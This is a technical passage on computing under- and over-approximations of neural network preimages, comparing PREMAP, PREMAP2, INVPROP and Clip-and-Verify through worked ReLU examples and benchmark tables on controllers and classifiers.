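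The argument for input splitting works if every neuron keeps its lower slope, but CROWN's rule chooses new slopes from the new ranges. When we cut the small network's square at $x_2 = 0$, the upper half has $z_1$ between −1 and 2 and $z_2$ between −2 and 1. CROWN's rule then picks slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, which gives the polytope $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$. The old polytope, $x_1 \ge ½$, contained the point (0.6, 0.1), and the new one doesn't. Both have area ½ in the upper half, so the new slopes change which points are covered but not the total area. A search on random samples can also return slopes that are worse than the old ones.

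For neuron splitting, keeping the slopes isn't always enough. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and a neuron in its second layer that receives

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.25.$$

Let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) + 0.1$, which is positive everywhere. If both lower slopes are zero, the lower bound is 0.1, and the under-approximation is the whole interval. Now split on $h$. On the active side, $x \ge 0.25$, the output is $h + 0.1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.15$. With slope zero for the first neuron, the lower bound there is −0.15 and the polytope is empty. The split removes the second neuron's approximation error, but the first neuron's error now affects the bound. The published proof doesn't account for this case because it assumes that a tighter bound in terms of $h$ is also tighter in terms of $x$. This can't happen when splitting on a neuron in the first hidden layer, because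 its input is exactly linear in $x$.

An implementation can ensure that splitting never makes the volume worse, whatever slopes the search returns, by reusing the old bounds. These are still valid on both parts, since each part lies inside the old region. For an under-approximation, the implementation can compare the old and new polytopes on each part and keep the larger one. For an over-approximation, it can use the old and new inequalities together.

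### Carrying a split through the network with β

Splitting on a neuron makes it stable, so its linear bounds are exact. The split also confines $x$ to a smaller region, which restricts every other neuron. Recomputing all their ranges with two linear programs per neuron would be slow. Zhang and colleagues instead adapt a technique from β-CROWN, the bounding method in the verifier α,β-CROWN, which adds the split's condition to the bound, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier $\beta \ge 0$.

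Suppose backward propagation has reached the layer of the split neuron and gives the lower bound $a^\top z + b$ on the output. On each side of the split on $z_j$, we can subtract something that is never negative there:

$$g \ge a^\top z + b + \beta z_j \quad \text{where } z_j \le 0,$$

$$g \ge a^\top z + b - \beta z_j \quad \text{where } z_j \ge 0.$$

Propagation then continues to the input as usual. Every $\beta \ge 0$ gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can tune $\beta$ together with $\alpha$ by gradient descent. With $\beta = 0$, the bound is the same as before. An upper bound uses the opposite signs.

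Adding a term that can only lower the bound seems pointless at first. It can help because it changes the coefficients for the earlier layers, where the relaxation errors are still to come. Take the same one-input network, but let the output be $0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, with another second-layer neuron passing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on unchanged. On the inactive side of $h$, where $x \le 0.25$, the output is $0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The minus sign calls for the upper line, $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12$, so the lower bound is $-0.2 - \tfrac12 x$ and certifies only $x \le -0.4$. With $\beta = 1$, the bound becomes

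$$0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + (\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.25) = 0.05.$$

The uncertain term cancels before it has to be replaced, and the polytope is now the whole inactive side. No choice of $\alpha$ could have done this, because $\alpha$ doesn't affect the upper line. In the earlier example, where the split made the active polytope empty, $\beta = 1$ also restores the old bound of 0.1.

When the split neuron is in the first hidden layer, there are no earlier relaxation errors for $\beta$ to cancel. A verifier still benefits from a nonzero $\beta$, because it takes the minimum over the whole box, including points on the wrong side of the split. On the side $z_1 \ge 0$ of the small network, the lower bound $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ has a minimum of −3 over the square. Subtracting $z_1$ gives the constant −1, which is the true minimum of $g$ on that side. But the polytope for the constant −1 is empty, while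 the polytope for $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ has area 0.5. With the slopes fixed, $\beta = 0$ always gives the best volume after a split in the first layer.

Zhang and colleagues found $\beta$ very useful for some under-approximations with noise on every pixel. For over-approximations, the tuned values of $\beta$ were almost always close to zero. The researchers suspect that the objective is too flat near zero for the search to make progress. For splits in the first layer, zero is the best value.

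### A deeper neuron does not divide the region along a plane

So far we have treated the two sides of a split as known regions. This works in the first hidden layer, because the condition $z_j \ge 0$ is a linear inequality in $x$. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples for the parking network, the dividing line is $x_2 = -0.99x_1 + 0.97$. The input of a deeper neuron $h$ is only piecewise linear, so the surface $h = 0$ can bend, and then the two sides can't both be polytopes.

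PREMAP therefore needs a dividing plane. It has linear lower and upper bounds, $\underline{h}$ and $\overline{h}$, on the neuron's input. Zhang and colleagues state that any linear function between these bounds can serve as the dividing plane, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeat the claim in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version. Such a plane produces polytopes that don't overlap, but the polytopes can be wrong.

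The one-input network shows this with the output

$$g = 0.1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.25.$$

The exact preimage of $g \ge 0$ is the interval from −1 to 0.35. With a lower slope of zero for the first neuron, the lower bound on $h$ is the constant −0.25. If we split the region by the sign of this bound, the "inactive" part is the whole interval from −1 to 1, because −0.25 ≤ 0 everywhere. The algorithm replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ with zero there and gets $g = 0.1$, so it includes the whole interval in the under-approximation. But at $x = 1$ the network gives $h = 0.75$ and $g = -0.65$, so that point is outside the preimage.

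The mistake is to treat the neuron as inactive at points where it isn't. For an under-approximation, each polytope may only contain points where the neuron certainly has the assumed sign:

- on the inactive side, require $\overline{h}(x) \le 0$;
- on the active side, require $\underline{h}(x) \ge 0$.

In the example, $\overline{h} = \tfrac12 x + 0.25$, so the inactive polytope runs from −1 to −½, where $g$ is 0.1. The active polytope is empty. The result covers a length of 0.5 out of 1.35, up from about 0.27 before the split.

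An over-approximation must contain every point of the preimage, so the bounds swap roles. Its inactive polytope must include every point where $h$ could be negative, $\underline{h}(x) \le 0$, and its active polytope must include every point where $h$ could be positive, $\overline{h}(x) \ge 0$. With a lower slope of 1 for the first neuron, the inactive polytope in the example runs from −1 to 0.25 and the active one from −½ to 0.35, and their union is exactly the preimage.

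The repaired under-approximation loses the points where the bounds do not determine the sign of $h$, here between −½ and 0.25. The polytopes of the repaired over-approximation overlap, so it is no longer a disjoint union, and their lengths add up to 2.1 although the union has length 1.35. Both problems disappear as splitting continues. Once the algorithm also splits on the sign of $x$, the neuron's input is exactly linear on each part, both bounds equal $h$, and the divider is exact. The algorithm therefore remains complete, provided that the implementation recomputes the dividers of earlier splits.

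Another solution is to cut along a plane without assuming anything about the neuron's sign. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, split the input space along arbitrary planes instead of single coordinates. Both parts of such a split are polytopes. The bounds remain correct as long as the tool recomputes the neurons' ranges on each part and keeps the relaxation for any neuron that is still unstable.

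PREMAP2, the later algorithm of Björklund and colleagues, keeps the exact condition. Its pseudocode splits a region into the points with $z < 0$ and the points with $z \ge 0$, where $z$ is the neuron's true input. Each piece of the result contains the points that satisfy the linear bounds and these sign conditions. This is sound, and running the network on a point shows whether it belongs to the piece. But if the neuron is in a deeper layer, the piece may not be a polytope, and a user who needs a list of linear inequalities still has to apply the repair.

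The original paper also defines its subregions by the neuron's exact sign and uses the linear divider only when it combines the polytopes, so the effect on published results depends on the code. If a program sorts its samples by the neuron's true sign, its volume estimates are correct, and the error appears only when it writes out the polytopes. PREMAP2's repository includes a modified version of the original PREMAP code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Premap2*, a catalogue page for the code.

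### What PREMAP2 changes

PREMAP2 follows the same loop and concentrates on neuron splitting. Its changes are mainly meant to reach the target with fewer splits and less computation per split, so that the method can also handle convolutional networks, the usual type for images. The first layer of one such network in Björklund and colleagues' experiments has 28,800 neurons, so the choice of which neuron to split matters a great deal.

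Balance is a poor guide to that choice. Two neurons may both divide the samples evenly although one has an output weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.01. Splitting the second removes almost no error. PREMAP2 therefore scores neurons by how much their relaxation loosens the bound on the output. Suppose this bound contains the neuron's input $z$ with coefficient $A$. Where $z$ is negative, the neuron really outputs zero, so the bound is off by $|Az|$. Three of the four scores in the final version measure this error in different ways:

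| Score | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| extra | average of $\lvert Az\rvert$ over the samples with negative $z$ | 1.0 |
| area | area under the error between the lower limit $l$ and zero, up to a constant factor | 0.75 |
| under | error at the lower limit, $\lvert Al\rvert$ | 0.5 |
| gap | distance between the ReLU and its upper line at $z = 0$ | 0.25 |

Before adding the scores, the algorithm divides each score by its largest value among the neurons. Björklund and colleagues found the weights by running many random combinations and fitting a model that predicts how quickly each combination improves the coverage ratio. Combinations of three to five scores did best, while giving the balance score more weight tended to slow the algorithm down.

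Another change concerns the ranges of the other neurons. Ordinary bound propagation carries the effect of a split only to later layers, but a condition on a deep neuron also restricts the earlier layers and the input. PREMAP2 writes the condition $z < 0$ with the neuron's linear lower bound in terms of an earlier layer, $\sum_k a_k z_k + b < 0$, and solves it for one earlier neuron at a time. If $a_j > 0$, this gives the new upper limit

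$$z_j < -\frac{1}{a_j}\Big(b + \sum_{k \ne j} \min(a_k l_k,\, a_k u_k)\Big).$$

A negative $a_j$ gives a new lower limit instead. For the condition $z \ge 0$, the algorithm uses the upper bound in the same way. It then updates the bounds of the later layers with simple bound propagation, without tuning.

In the one-input network, a lower slope of 1 turns the condition $h < 0$ into $x - 0.25 < 0$. The upper limit of $x$ therefore falls from 1 to 0.25, and the upper line of the first neuron becomes $0.2x + 0.2$. For the output $0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, this raises the lower bound on the inactive side to $0.1 - 0.2x$, which is positive there. The polytope again covers the whole inactive side, without any $\beta$.

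The method can also miss information, because it uses one condition at a time and assumes the most favourable values for all other neurons. In the small network, $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ together imply $x_1 \ge 0$. Each condition alone implies only $x_1 \ge -1$, which the box already guarantees. The extra propagation takes time, and Björklund and colleagues found that it had only a minor effect overall in their tests. They suggest switching it off for larger networks.

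The new limits also help PREMAP2 draw new samples when a subregion has too few. According to Björklund and colleagues, the original PREMAP only divides its initial samples among the subregions, so ten even splits leave about ten of 10,000 samples in each. PREMAP2 uses hit-and-run sampling, which needs a polytope around the subregion. It builds this polytope from the same inequalities that repair an over-approximation, $\underline{h} < 0$ on the inactive side and $\overline{h} \ge 0$ on the active side. The polytope can contain points where the neuron has the wrong sign, so the algorithm runs the network on each new point and discards any that fall outside the subregion.

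Finally, PREMAP2 avoids computing bounds where the samples suggest they aren't needed. Besides dropping or keeping whole subregions, it looks for unstable neurons whose input has the same sign at every sample. Either the other sign is impossible and the computed range is too wide, or the other sign occurs only in a very small part of the subregion. One run of the network on the samples finds all such neurons, and the algorithm splits on them together before the slow step of computing bounds. It can ignore the sides of these splits that contain no samples for an under-approximation, but not for an over-approximation.

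In tests that switched off one change at a time, the new scores helped most, followed by these shortcuts.

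## Using the output constraint to shrink an over-approximation

Splitting tightens an over-approximation by shrinking the regions on which the bounds have to hold. The output set can also help, because an over-approximation only has to contain the inputs that the network maps into that set, so its bounds may be wrong for all other inputs. PREMAP's bounds still hold for every input in the region, because it computes each neuron's range over the whole region and uses the output set only at the end, when it turns the finished bounds into inequalities. INVPROP (Inverse Propagation for Neural Network Verification), the algorithm of Kotha and colleagues, uses the output set from the start.

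### Bounding the preimage in one direction

Given a direction, written as a vector $c$, INVPROP looks for the smallest value that $c \cdot x$ takes on the preimage:

$$\min_x \; c \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in C, \;\; g_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for all } i.$$

If $m$ is at most this minimum, every point of the preimage satisfies $c \cdot x \ge m$. Several such inequalities together define a polytope that contains the preimage. In the small network, the smallest value of $x_1$ on the preimage is 0, so the direction $c = (1, 0)$ gives $x_1 \ge 0$, which is the right half of the square.

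The user chooses the directions. In two dimensions, Kotha and colleagues use 40, spaced 9 degrees apart. A box in $d$ dimensions needs only $2d$ directions, two for each coordinate. When the network has many inputs, a rounder shape would need far too many directions, so they expect the method to work best with boxes.

A mixed-integer linear program with one binary variable per unstable neuron can find the exact minimum, but this can take exponential time. INVPROP therefore drops the binary variables and lets each neuron's output lie anywhere in the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Every point of the preimage still satisfies all the conditions, so the new minimum can be lower than the true one but never higher, and the resulting inequality is sound.

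On the whole square, the linear program achieves nothing. The relaxed output condition is $x_1 + 1 \ge 0$, which already holds everywhere. But suppose we first split the square at $x_1 = 0$. On the left half, both neurons receive inputs between −2 and 1, so their upper lines are $(z + 2)/3$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{z_1 + 2}{3} + \frac{z_2 + 2}{3} - 1 = \frac{2x_1 + 1}{3} \ge 0.$$

It follows that $x_1 \ge -½$, so half of the left half is gone.

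### The multiplier γ

Linear programs are still too slow for what INVPROP needs, because it also recomputes both ends of every neuron's range, many times over. It replaces the linear program with its Lagrangian dual, which moves the output condition into the objective. For any multipliers $\gamma_i \ge 0$,

$$\min_{x \in C,\; g(x) \ge 0} c \cdot x \;\;\ge\;\; \min_{x \in C} \Big( c \cdot x - \sum_i \gamma_i\, g_i(x) \Big).$$

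This holds because every $g_i$ is nonnegative on the preimage, so subtracting $\gamma_i g_i$ cannot raise the objective there. The right-hand side has no output condition, so it is a problem that ordinary bound propagation solves, for a network with an extra connection that carries the input to the output. Backward propagation replaces the network with linear bounds. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box when each coordinate with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit.

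On the left half of the small network's square, the function to minimise is $x_1 - \gamma (2x_1 + 1)/3$:

| $\gamma$ | Function to minimise | Lower bound on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1$ | −1 |
| 1 | $\tfrac13 x_1 - \tfrac13$ | −0.67 |
| 1.5 | $-\tfrac12$ | −0.5 |
| 3 | $-x_1 - 1$ | −1 |

With $\gamma = 0$, the output condition has no effect and the method is ordinary bound propagation. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the bound is as good as the linear program's. Larger values make it worse again, but every row is a correct bound, so INVPROP can search for good values of $\gamma$ and the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent and stop at any time. $\gamma$ is a multiplier for the output condition, just as $\beta$ in the previous section is a multiplier for a split condition.

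### Repeated rounds

The new limit $x_1 \ge -½$ makes the box smaller, which narrows the neurons' ranges and lowers their upper lines. We can then apply the output condition again. In general, if $x_1$ lies between $-t$ and 0, both neurons' inputs lie between $-t - 1$ and 1, and the relaxed condition is

$$\frac{2x_1 + 2t + 2}{t + 2} - 1 \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad x_1 \ge -\frac{t}{2}.$$

Every round halves the remaining strip. Its left edge moves from −1 to −½, −¼, −⅛ and so on, and after ten rounds the strip is less than 0.001 wide. The strip never disappears, because the preimage contains two points of the left half, (0, 1) and (0, −1).

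In this example, only the input limits are passed from one round to the next. INVPROP also uses the output condition to tighten the neurons' ranges, by minimising and maximising $z_j$ instead of $c \cdot x$. In ordinary bound propagation, a neuron's range depends only on earlier layers, so one pass from the first layer to the last is enough. With the output condition, it also depends on the relaxation of all later layers, which depends on those layers' own ranges. Tightening a late layer's range can therefore tighten an early one, which can then tighten the late one again. INVPROP goes through the layers from last to first and repeats this until the bounds stop improving.

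Kotha and colleagues illustrate the effect with the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$, inputs from −2 to 2 and outputs from 1 to 1.02. The input limits put the first neuron's input between −2 and 2. The conditions after the ReLU limit it only to at most 1.02. Together, they narrow it to between 0 and 0.01. With the linear relaxation, the upper bound reaches 0.01 in the first round, while the lower bound moves from −2 to −1.2, −0.014 and −0.004, and converges to 0. In one of their control problems, repeated rounds narrowed the ranges in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the over-approximation by four orders of magnitude.

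The repetition is slow in deep networks because each round bounds every layer, and bounding one layer takes a pass through the whole network. The time per round therefore grows with the square of the depth. Kotha and colleagues contrast this with ordinary verification, where the time grows linearly with depth. Their comparison assumes a verifier that computes the intermediate ranges once and then improves only the output bound, which *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes as common practice. To save time, INVPROP can apply the output condition only to the layers closest to the output. The tightened ranges also don't depend on $c$, so INVPROP computes them once and uses them for all 40 directions.

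### The limit of a convex set

The inequalities $c \cdot x \ge m$ always define a convex set, so the over-approximation cannot be smaller than the convex hull of the preimage, no matter how many rounds or directions are used. For the small network, this hull is the right half of the square, with coverage ratio 1.6, and even the mixed-integer program cannot shrink the over-approximation further.

A union of several convex sets can do better. Suppose we cut the square into four quadrants. In the two left quadrants, one neuron is always inactive, and the relaxed condition leaves only the points (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the upper right quadrant, the first neuron is always active and the second is unstable, so the condition is

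$$x_1 + x_2 + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} - 1 \ge 0, \quad \text{or} \quad 3x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.$$

This cuts a triangle of area 1/6 off the quadrant. The lower right quadrant is its mirror image, so the total area is 1.67 and the coverage ratio is 1.33. With exact minimisation in each quadrant, the ratio would be 1.2. A few splits with a rough relaxation can therefore give a tighter over-approximation than an exact solver limited to a single convex set.

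### Going back several time steps

Kotha and colleagues developed INVPROP partly for backward reachability, the problem of finding all states from which a controlled system reaches a given set, such as an obstacle, after a number of steps.

Their main test is a vehicle on a line, known in control theory as a double integrator. Its state consists of a position $p$ and a velocity $v$, and a neural network chooses the acceleration $u$:

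$$p' = p + v + \tfrac12 u, \qquad v' = v + u.$$

The obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. One time step, including the motion, can be written as a ReLU network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons. Ten steps form a 21-layer network.

Going back ten steps by over-approximating the preimage of the obstacle, treating the result as the new obstacle, and repeating compounds the error, because each step also computes the preimage of the previous step's false region. For example, suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees per step and the target is an upright square. The exact preimage is a tilted square of the same area, and the smallest upright box around it has twice that area. If each box becomes the next target, the area doubles at every step, so after ten steps the box has 1,024 times the area of the exact preimage, even though each step used the smallest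 possible box. Treating the ten steps as one map avoids this error, because ten rotations by 45 degrees amount to a quarter turn, and the preimage is again an upright square.

ReBreach-LP, an earlier method by Rober and colleagues, loses precision in this way. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) describes it as keeping one box per time step. INVPROP instead chains the copies of the network together and bounds the preimage of the original obstacle. When it adds another step, it reuses the ranges already tightened for the later steps and computes only the new ones.

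| System | Method | Size of the over-approximation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, 10 steps | ReBreach-LP, with splitting | ratio 4,021 | 42.9 s |
| Double integrator, 10 steps | INVPROP, without splitting | ratio 1.46 | 17.9 s |
| Quadrotor, 1 step | ReBreach-LP, no partitions | volume 64 | 11.8 s |
| Quadrotor, 1 step | ReBreach-LP, 15,625 partitions | volume 0.064 | 662 s |
| Quadrotor, 1 step | INVPROP, no partitions | volume 0.0000249 | 214 s |

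A ratio of 4,021 after ten steps is a factor of about 2.3 per step, which is plausible for boxes around slanted preimages. Part of INVPROP's advantage comes from its 40 directions, since a box could not have fit these shapes so closely. Relaxation errors can build up over a chain of ten networks, but they stayed small here, since the ratio was 1.46.

The quadrotor has three position and three velocity coordinates. Kotha and colleagues wanted to prove that it can't hit an obstacle from a given set of starting states, so they bounded only the three positions. Both methods therefore return boxes, which makes this a fairer test of the output condition. The paper's text reports a 257-fold improvement over the partitioned ReBreach-LP, but the volumes in its results differ by a factor of about 2,570. Kotha and colleagues left out a newer method by Everett and colleagues because its implementation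 became numerically unstable over ten steps.

When disturbances make the next state uncertain, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes the states from which a system may reach a set from those from which it must reach it. Proving that a vehicle avoids an obstacle requires an over-approximation of the states that may lead to the obstacle, while proving that it reaches its destination requires an under-approximation of the states that must lead there.

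### Certified outliers

The detector of familiar inputs has a preimage that is far from convex, so it shows the effect of splitting on a trained network. Kotha and colleagues trained it on two separate clusters of points in the square $[-2, 2]^2$, and on random points away from both clusters as examples of unfamiliar inputs. To express the detector's condition $\max(y_0, y_1) \ge y_2$ with ReLUs, they write the maximum as

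$$\max(y_0, y_1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_0 - y_1) + y_1.$$

The score $y_1$ also has to pass through the added ReLU layer unchanged. If $M$ is a lower bound on $y_1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1 - M) + M$ equals $y_1$. This neuron is then always active, so it adds no relaxation error.

| Method | Regions | Direction | Coverage ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | over | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
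| INVPROP | 1 | over | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP | 4 | over | 1.14 | 12.0 s |
| PREMAP2 | as needed | over | 1.1 | 2.9 s |
| PREMAP2 | as needed | under | 0.9 | 6.9 s |

On a single region, the mixed-integer program and INVPROP use the same 40 directions, so INVPROP's higher ratio (4.39, compared with 1.47) is due to its relaxation. Cutting the square into four quadrants reduces INVPROP's ratio to 1.14, which is lower than the exact mixed-integer program achieved with one convex set, and takes less than a hundredth of the time.

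The last two rows come from Björklund and colleagues, who ran PREMAP2 on the same network. The times are not directly comparable, because PREMAP2 ran on a CPU and INVPROP on a GPU, and because PREMAP2 stops once it reaches a target, here 1.1 or 0.9. Still, PREMAP2 produced a slightly tighter result in less time on what is usually slower hardware, so the output condition is not essential for a network with two inputs.

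PREMAP2's under-approximation certifies non-outliers, in addition to the outliers certified by the over-approximation. When the under-approximation has 0.9 times the preimage's area and the over-approximation has 1.1 times, the undecided points between them cover about 20% of the preimage's area.

### An under-approximation from the complement

INVPROP can't produce an under-approximation directly, because its tightened ranges hold only on the preimage. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output $g = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The preimage of $g \ge 0$ is the interval from −1 to 0. Using this output condition, INVPROP correctly lowers the upper bound on the neuron's input to zero. If we then treated the neuron as inactive on the whole region, we would get $g = 0$ everywhere and wrongly include $x = 1$, where $g = -1$, in the under-approximation. This would be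 circular, because we would be assuming the output condition in order to prove it.

The complement offers a way around this: over-approximate the inputs that violate the output condition and keep the rest. In the small network, the violating inputs have $g < 0$. We can include the boundary and over-approximate the preimage of $g \le 0$. Since both ReLUs are at least zero and at least as large as their inputs, $g \le 0$ implies

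$$x_1 \le ½, \qquad x_1 + x_2 \le 1, \qquad x_1 - x_2 \le 1.$$

These inequalities and the limits of the square define a polygon with six corners and area 2.75. The polygon is exactly the preimage of $g \le 0$, which is convex because $g$ is convex. The rest of the square, together with the boundary it shares with the polygon, is the preimage of $g \ge 0$ and has area 1.25.

The result is a square with a polygon cut out of it rather than a polytope. A point in the square belongs to the result if it breaks at least one of the three inequalities. We can split the result into three polytopes that don't overlap: the points that break the first inequality, those that satisfy the first but break the second, and those that satisfy the first two but break the third. Their areas are 1, 0.125 and 0.125.

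The number of combinations in this conversion grows quickly with the number of output inequalities. Each inequality needs its own over-approximation, and the under-approximation consists of the points outside all of them. With three output inequalities and 40 sides per polytope, a point must violate at least one of the 40 inequalities of each polytope, which allows up to $40^3 = 64{,}000$ combinations. It is still easy to check whether a given point belongs to the set and to estimate the set's volume from samples, but minimizing a linear function over the set may require a separate linear program for every combination.

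*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) turns an over-approximation into an under-approximation without using the complement. The method first minimises and maximises each state coordinate subject to the next state lying in the target, which gives a box around the preimage. It then searches for the largest part of this box whose possible next states provably all lie in the target. For the small network, the box around the preimage is the right half of the square. The largest box inside the preimage is $x_1 \ge ½$, with coverage ratio 0.8, and the linear lower bound $2x_1 - 1$ proves that it is valid. This under-approximation misses the ends of the arms but needs only one box.

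Albool and Shoukry's algorithm, BernBRS, avoids the circular argument in another way. It alternates between bounding the network forwards and using the output condition to shrink the ranges of neurons and inputs backwards. For the under-approximation, it keeps only points within the shrunken ranges, where the bounds are valid. In the example with $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, this means keeping the condition $x \le 0$, which excludes $x = 1$. However, these ranges can describe a region that isn't a polytope.

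BernBRS handles networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs, so its results don't carry over directly. Albool and Shoukry tested it on 108 boxes around images, with output sets chosen so that the preimage fills about half of each box. A baseline modelled on the method of Rober and colleagues returned the whole box as its over-approximation in 105 cases, giving a coverage ratio of about 2. In similar time, BernBRS achieved an average ratio of about 1.1 on one of the small digit classifiers. On one of the largest networks, with 2.3 million parameters, its average was 1.97, so a fixed budget of splits barely shrank the over-approximation there, even with the output condition.

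### Cutting the input region in ordinary verifiers

Ordinary verifiers can use the output condition too. A counterexample to a property is an input in the preimage of the forbidden outputs, so the property holds if an over-approximation of that preimage is empty. Suppose we want to prove that $g < 0$ wherever $x_1 \le -0.1$ in the small network's square. The linear upper bound on this region reaches 0.18 at the right edge, so a single pass returns "unknown". But if we assume $g \ge 0$ and repeat the rounds described above, the lower limit on $x_1$ rises to $-0.39$, then $-0.12$, and then $0.003$. The last limit contradicts $x_1 \le -0.1$, which proves without any splits that no counterexample exists.

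Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to the verifier α,β-CROWN. On four networks that classify digits, with 50 images each, this raised the number of verified images from 149 to 154. DeepSRGR, which uses output conditions with a linear programming solver, verified 133 and took between 13 minutes and two and a half hours per image on average, while α,β-CROWN with INVPROP took less than nine seconds. The largest test was an object detector with 167,000 neurons. Of 116 cases that α,β-CROWN couldn't settle immediately, it verified 48 within five minutes, and adding INVPROP verified six more. Kotha and colleagues applied the output condition only to the last two hidden layers of this network. The gains are modest compared with those in backward reachability, probably because the input region around an image is already small and ordinary bounds are much tighter there.

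Zhou and colleagues use output conditions with less computation. When a verifier fails to prove $g \ge 0$ on a box, it still has a linear lower bound $\underline{g}$. The property holds wherever $\underline{g}(x) \ge 0$, so only the part of the box with $\underline{g}(x) \le 0$ needs more work. Clip-and-Verify has two ways of cutting the box down to this part before continuing.

Relaxed clipping computes the smallest box around the remaining part. It solves the inequality for one coordinate at a time, assuming the most favourable values for the others, as PREMAP2 does with a split condition. It then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all neurons on the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while propagating the bounds again could take 10 seconds.

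Complete clipping keeps the slanted edge of the remaining part when it bounds a neuron's input. Suppose a neuron in the first layer receives $2x_1 + x_2$, and the remaining part of the square is $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. The smallest box around this part is still the whole square, where the neuron's input can be as low as −3. But on the remaining part, the input is at least −1, because it equals $x_1$, which is at least −1, plus a nonnegative number. For a single inequality, complete clipping finds such bounds with one multiplier, whose best value it can compute exactly by sorting the coordinates. For several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial linear programming solver that Zhou and colleagues stopped early took 2.47 seconds.

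They counted the subproblems on three benchmarks from the verification competition:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million (151 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
| lsnc | 142 million | 92 million (99 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.7 million (1,194 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always leaves the fewest subproblems, reducing them by 96% on lsnc, but the extra work per subproblem can take more time than it saves. On nn4sys, it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping. It helps most on very hard problems. For one drone controller, complete clipping finished in 29 hours, while neither the original verifier nor relaxed clipping finished within three days.

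Clip-and-Verify uses the complement construction but discards the under-approximation. The parts it cuts away form a proven under-approximation of the preimage of $g \ge 0$, leaving an over-approximation of the counterexamples. A verifier can discard the proven parts because it only has to check whether any counterexamples remain. A preimage algorithm could use the same cuts, but it would have to store the removed parts and measure their volume.

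## Tightness and computing time of the two directions

On most published benchmarks, an over-approximation reaches its target sooner than an under-approximation, in some cases more than ten times as fast. The difference depends largely on how much of the input region the preimage fills, so the under-approximation can be faster for a different output set on the same network.

### Parking and collision avoidance

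Zhang and colleagues ran PREMAP, INVPROP and the exact method of Matoba and Fleuret on small networks. The parking network in this test has one hidden layer of 20 neurons, not the two layers of ten in the earlier example. The input region is the whole square $[0, 2]^2$, and the results are averages over the four lots.

The collision-avoidance benchmark has nine networks, each with 21 hidden neurons, and the output set is the advisory "Clear of Conflict". The relative altitude ranges from −8,000 to 8,000, the aircraft's own climb rate from −100 to 100, and the time from 0 to 40. The intruder's climb rate is fixed at 30. PREMAP split input coordinates and stopped at a coverage ratio of 0.9 for under-approximations and 1.1 for over-approximations. Every run reached its target before any limit on time or rounds.

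| Task | Method | Direction | Polytopes | Coverage ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | exact | | 13 | 1 | 3,175 s |
| Parking | PREMAP | under | 4 | 0.945 | 1.12 s |
| Parking | PREMAP | over | 4 | 1.081 | 1.15 s |
| Parking | INVPROP | under | – | 0.909 | 2.40 s |
| Parking | INVPROP | over | – | 1.059 | 0.84 s |
| Collision avoidance | exact | | 131 | 1 | 6,363 s |
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | under | 15 | 0.908 | 10.8 s |
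| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | over | 1 | 1.041 | 1.0 s |

PREMAP was almost 3,000 times as fast as the exact method on the parking task, but this gap is probably due more to that particular method than to exact computation in general. One layer of 20 neurons cuts a plane into at most 211 pieces, so the exact method took at least 15 seconds per piece. The marching algorithm of Vincent and Schwager processed 33,946 pieces of a 400-neuron network in 16 minutes, or about 0.03 seconds per piece. At that speed, it would need about 6 seconds for the parking network and at most 45 seconds for a collision-avoidance network. These estimates are rough because that speed was measured on a different computer and a different network, but they suggest that a good exact method might take only about five times as long as PREMAP's under-approximation on networks this small.

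### Three controllers

The controllers are larger. Cartpole and Lunarlander, which also appeared in the quantitative verification runs, have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Dubinsrejoin, which steers a wingman aircraft to a position near a lead aircraft, has eight inputs and two layers of 256. Here PREMAP stopped at a ratio of 0.75 or 1.25, with a limit of 1,000 rounds instead of a time limit. Zhang and colleagues varied the range of one input and left the others unchanged. All runs in the table reached their targets:

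| Controller and varied input | Polytopes, under | Polytopes, over | Time, under | Time, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, angular velocity −2 to −1 | 25 | 1 | 13.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Cartpole, angular velocity −2 to 0 | 66 | 22 | 30.6 s | 11.5 s |
| Lunarlander, narrowest velocity range | 18 | 1 | 14.5 s | 2.4 s |
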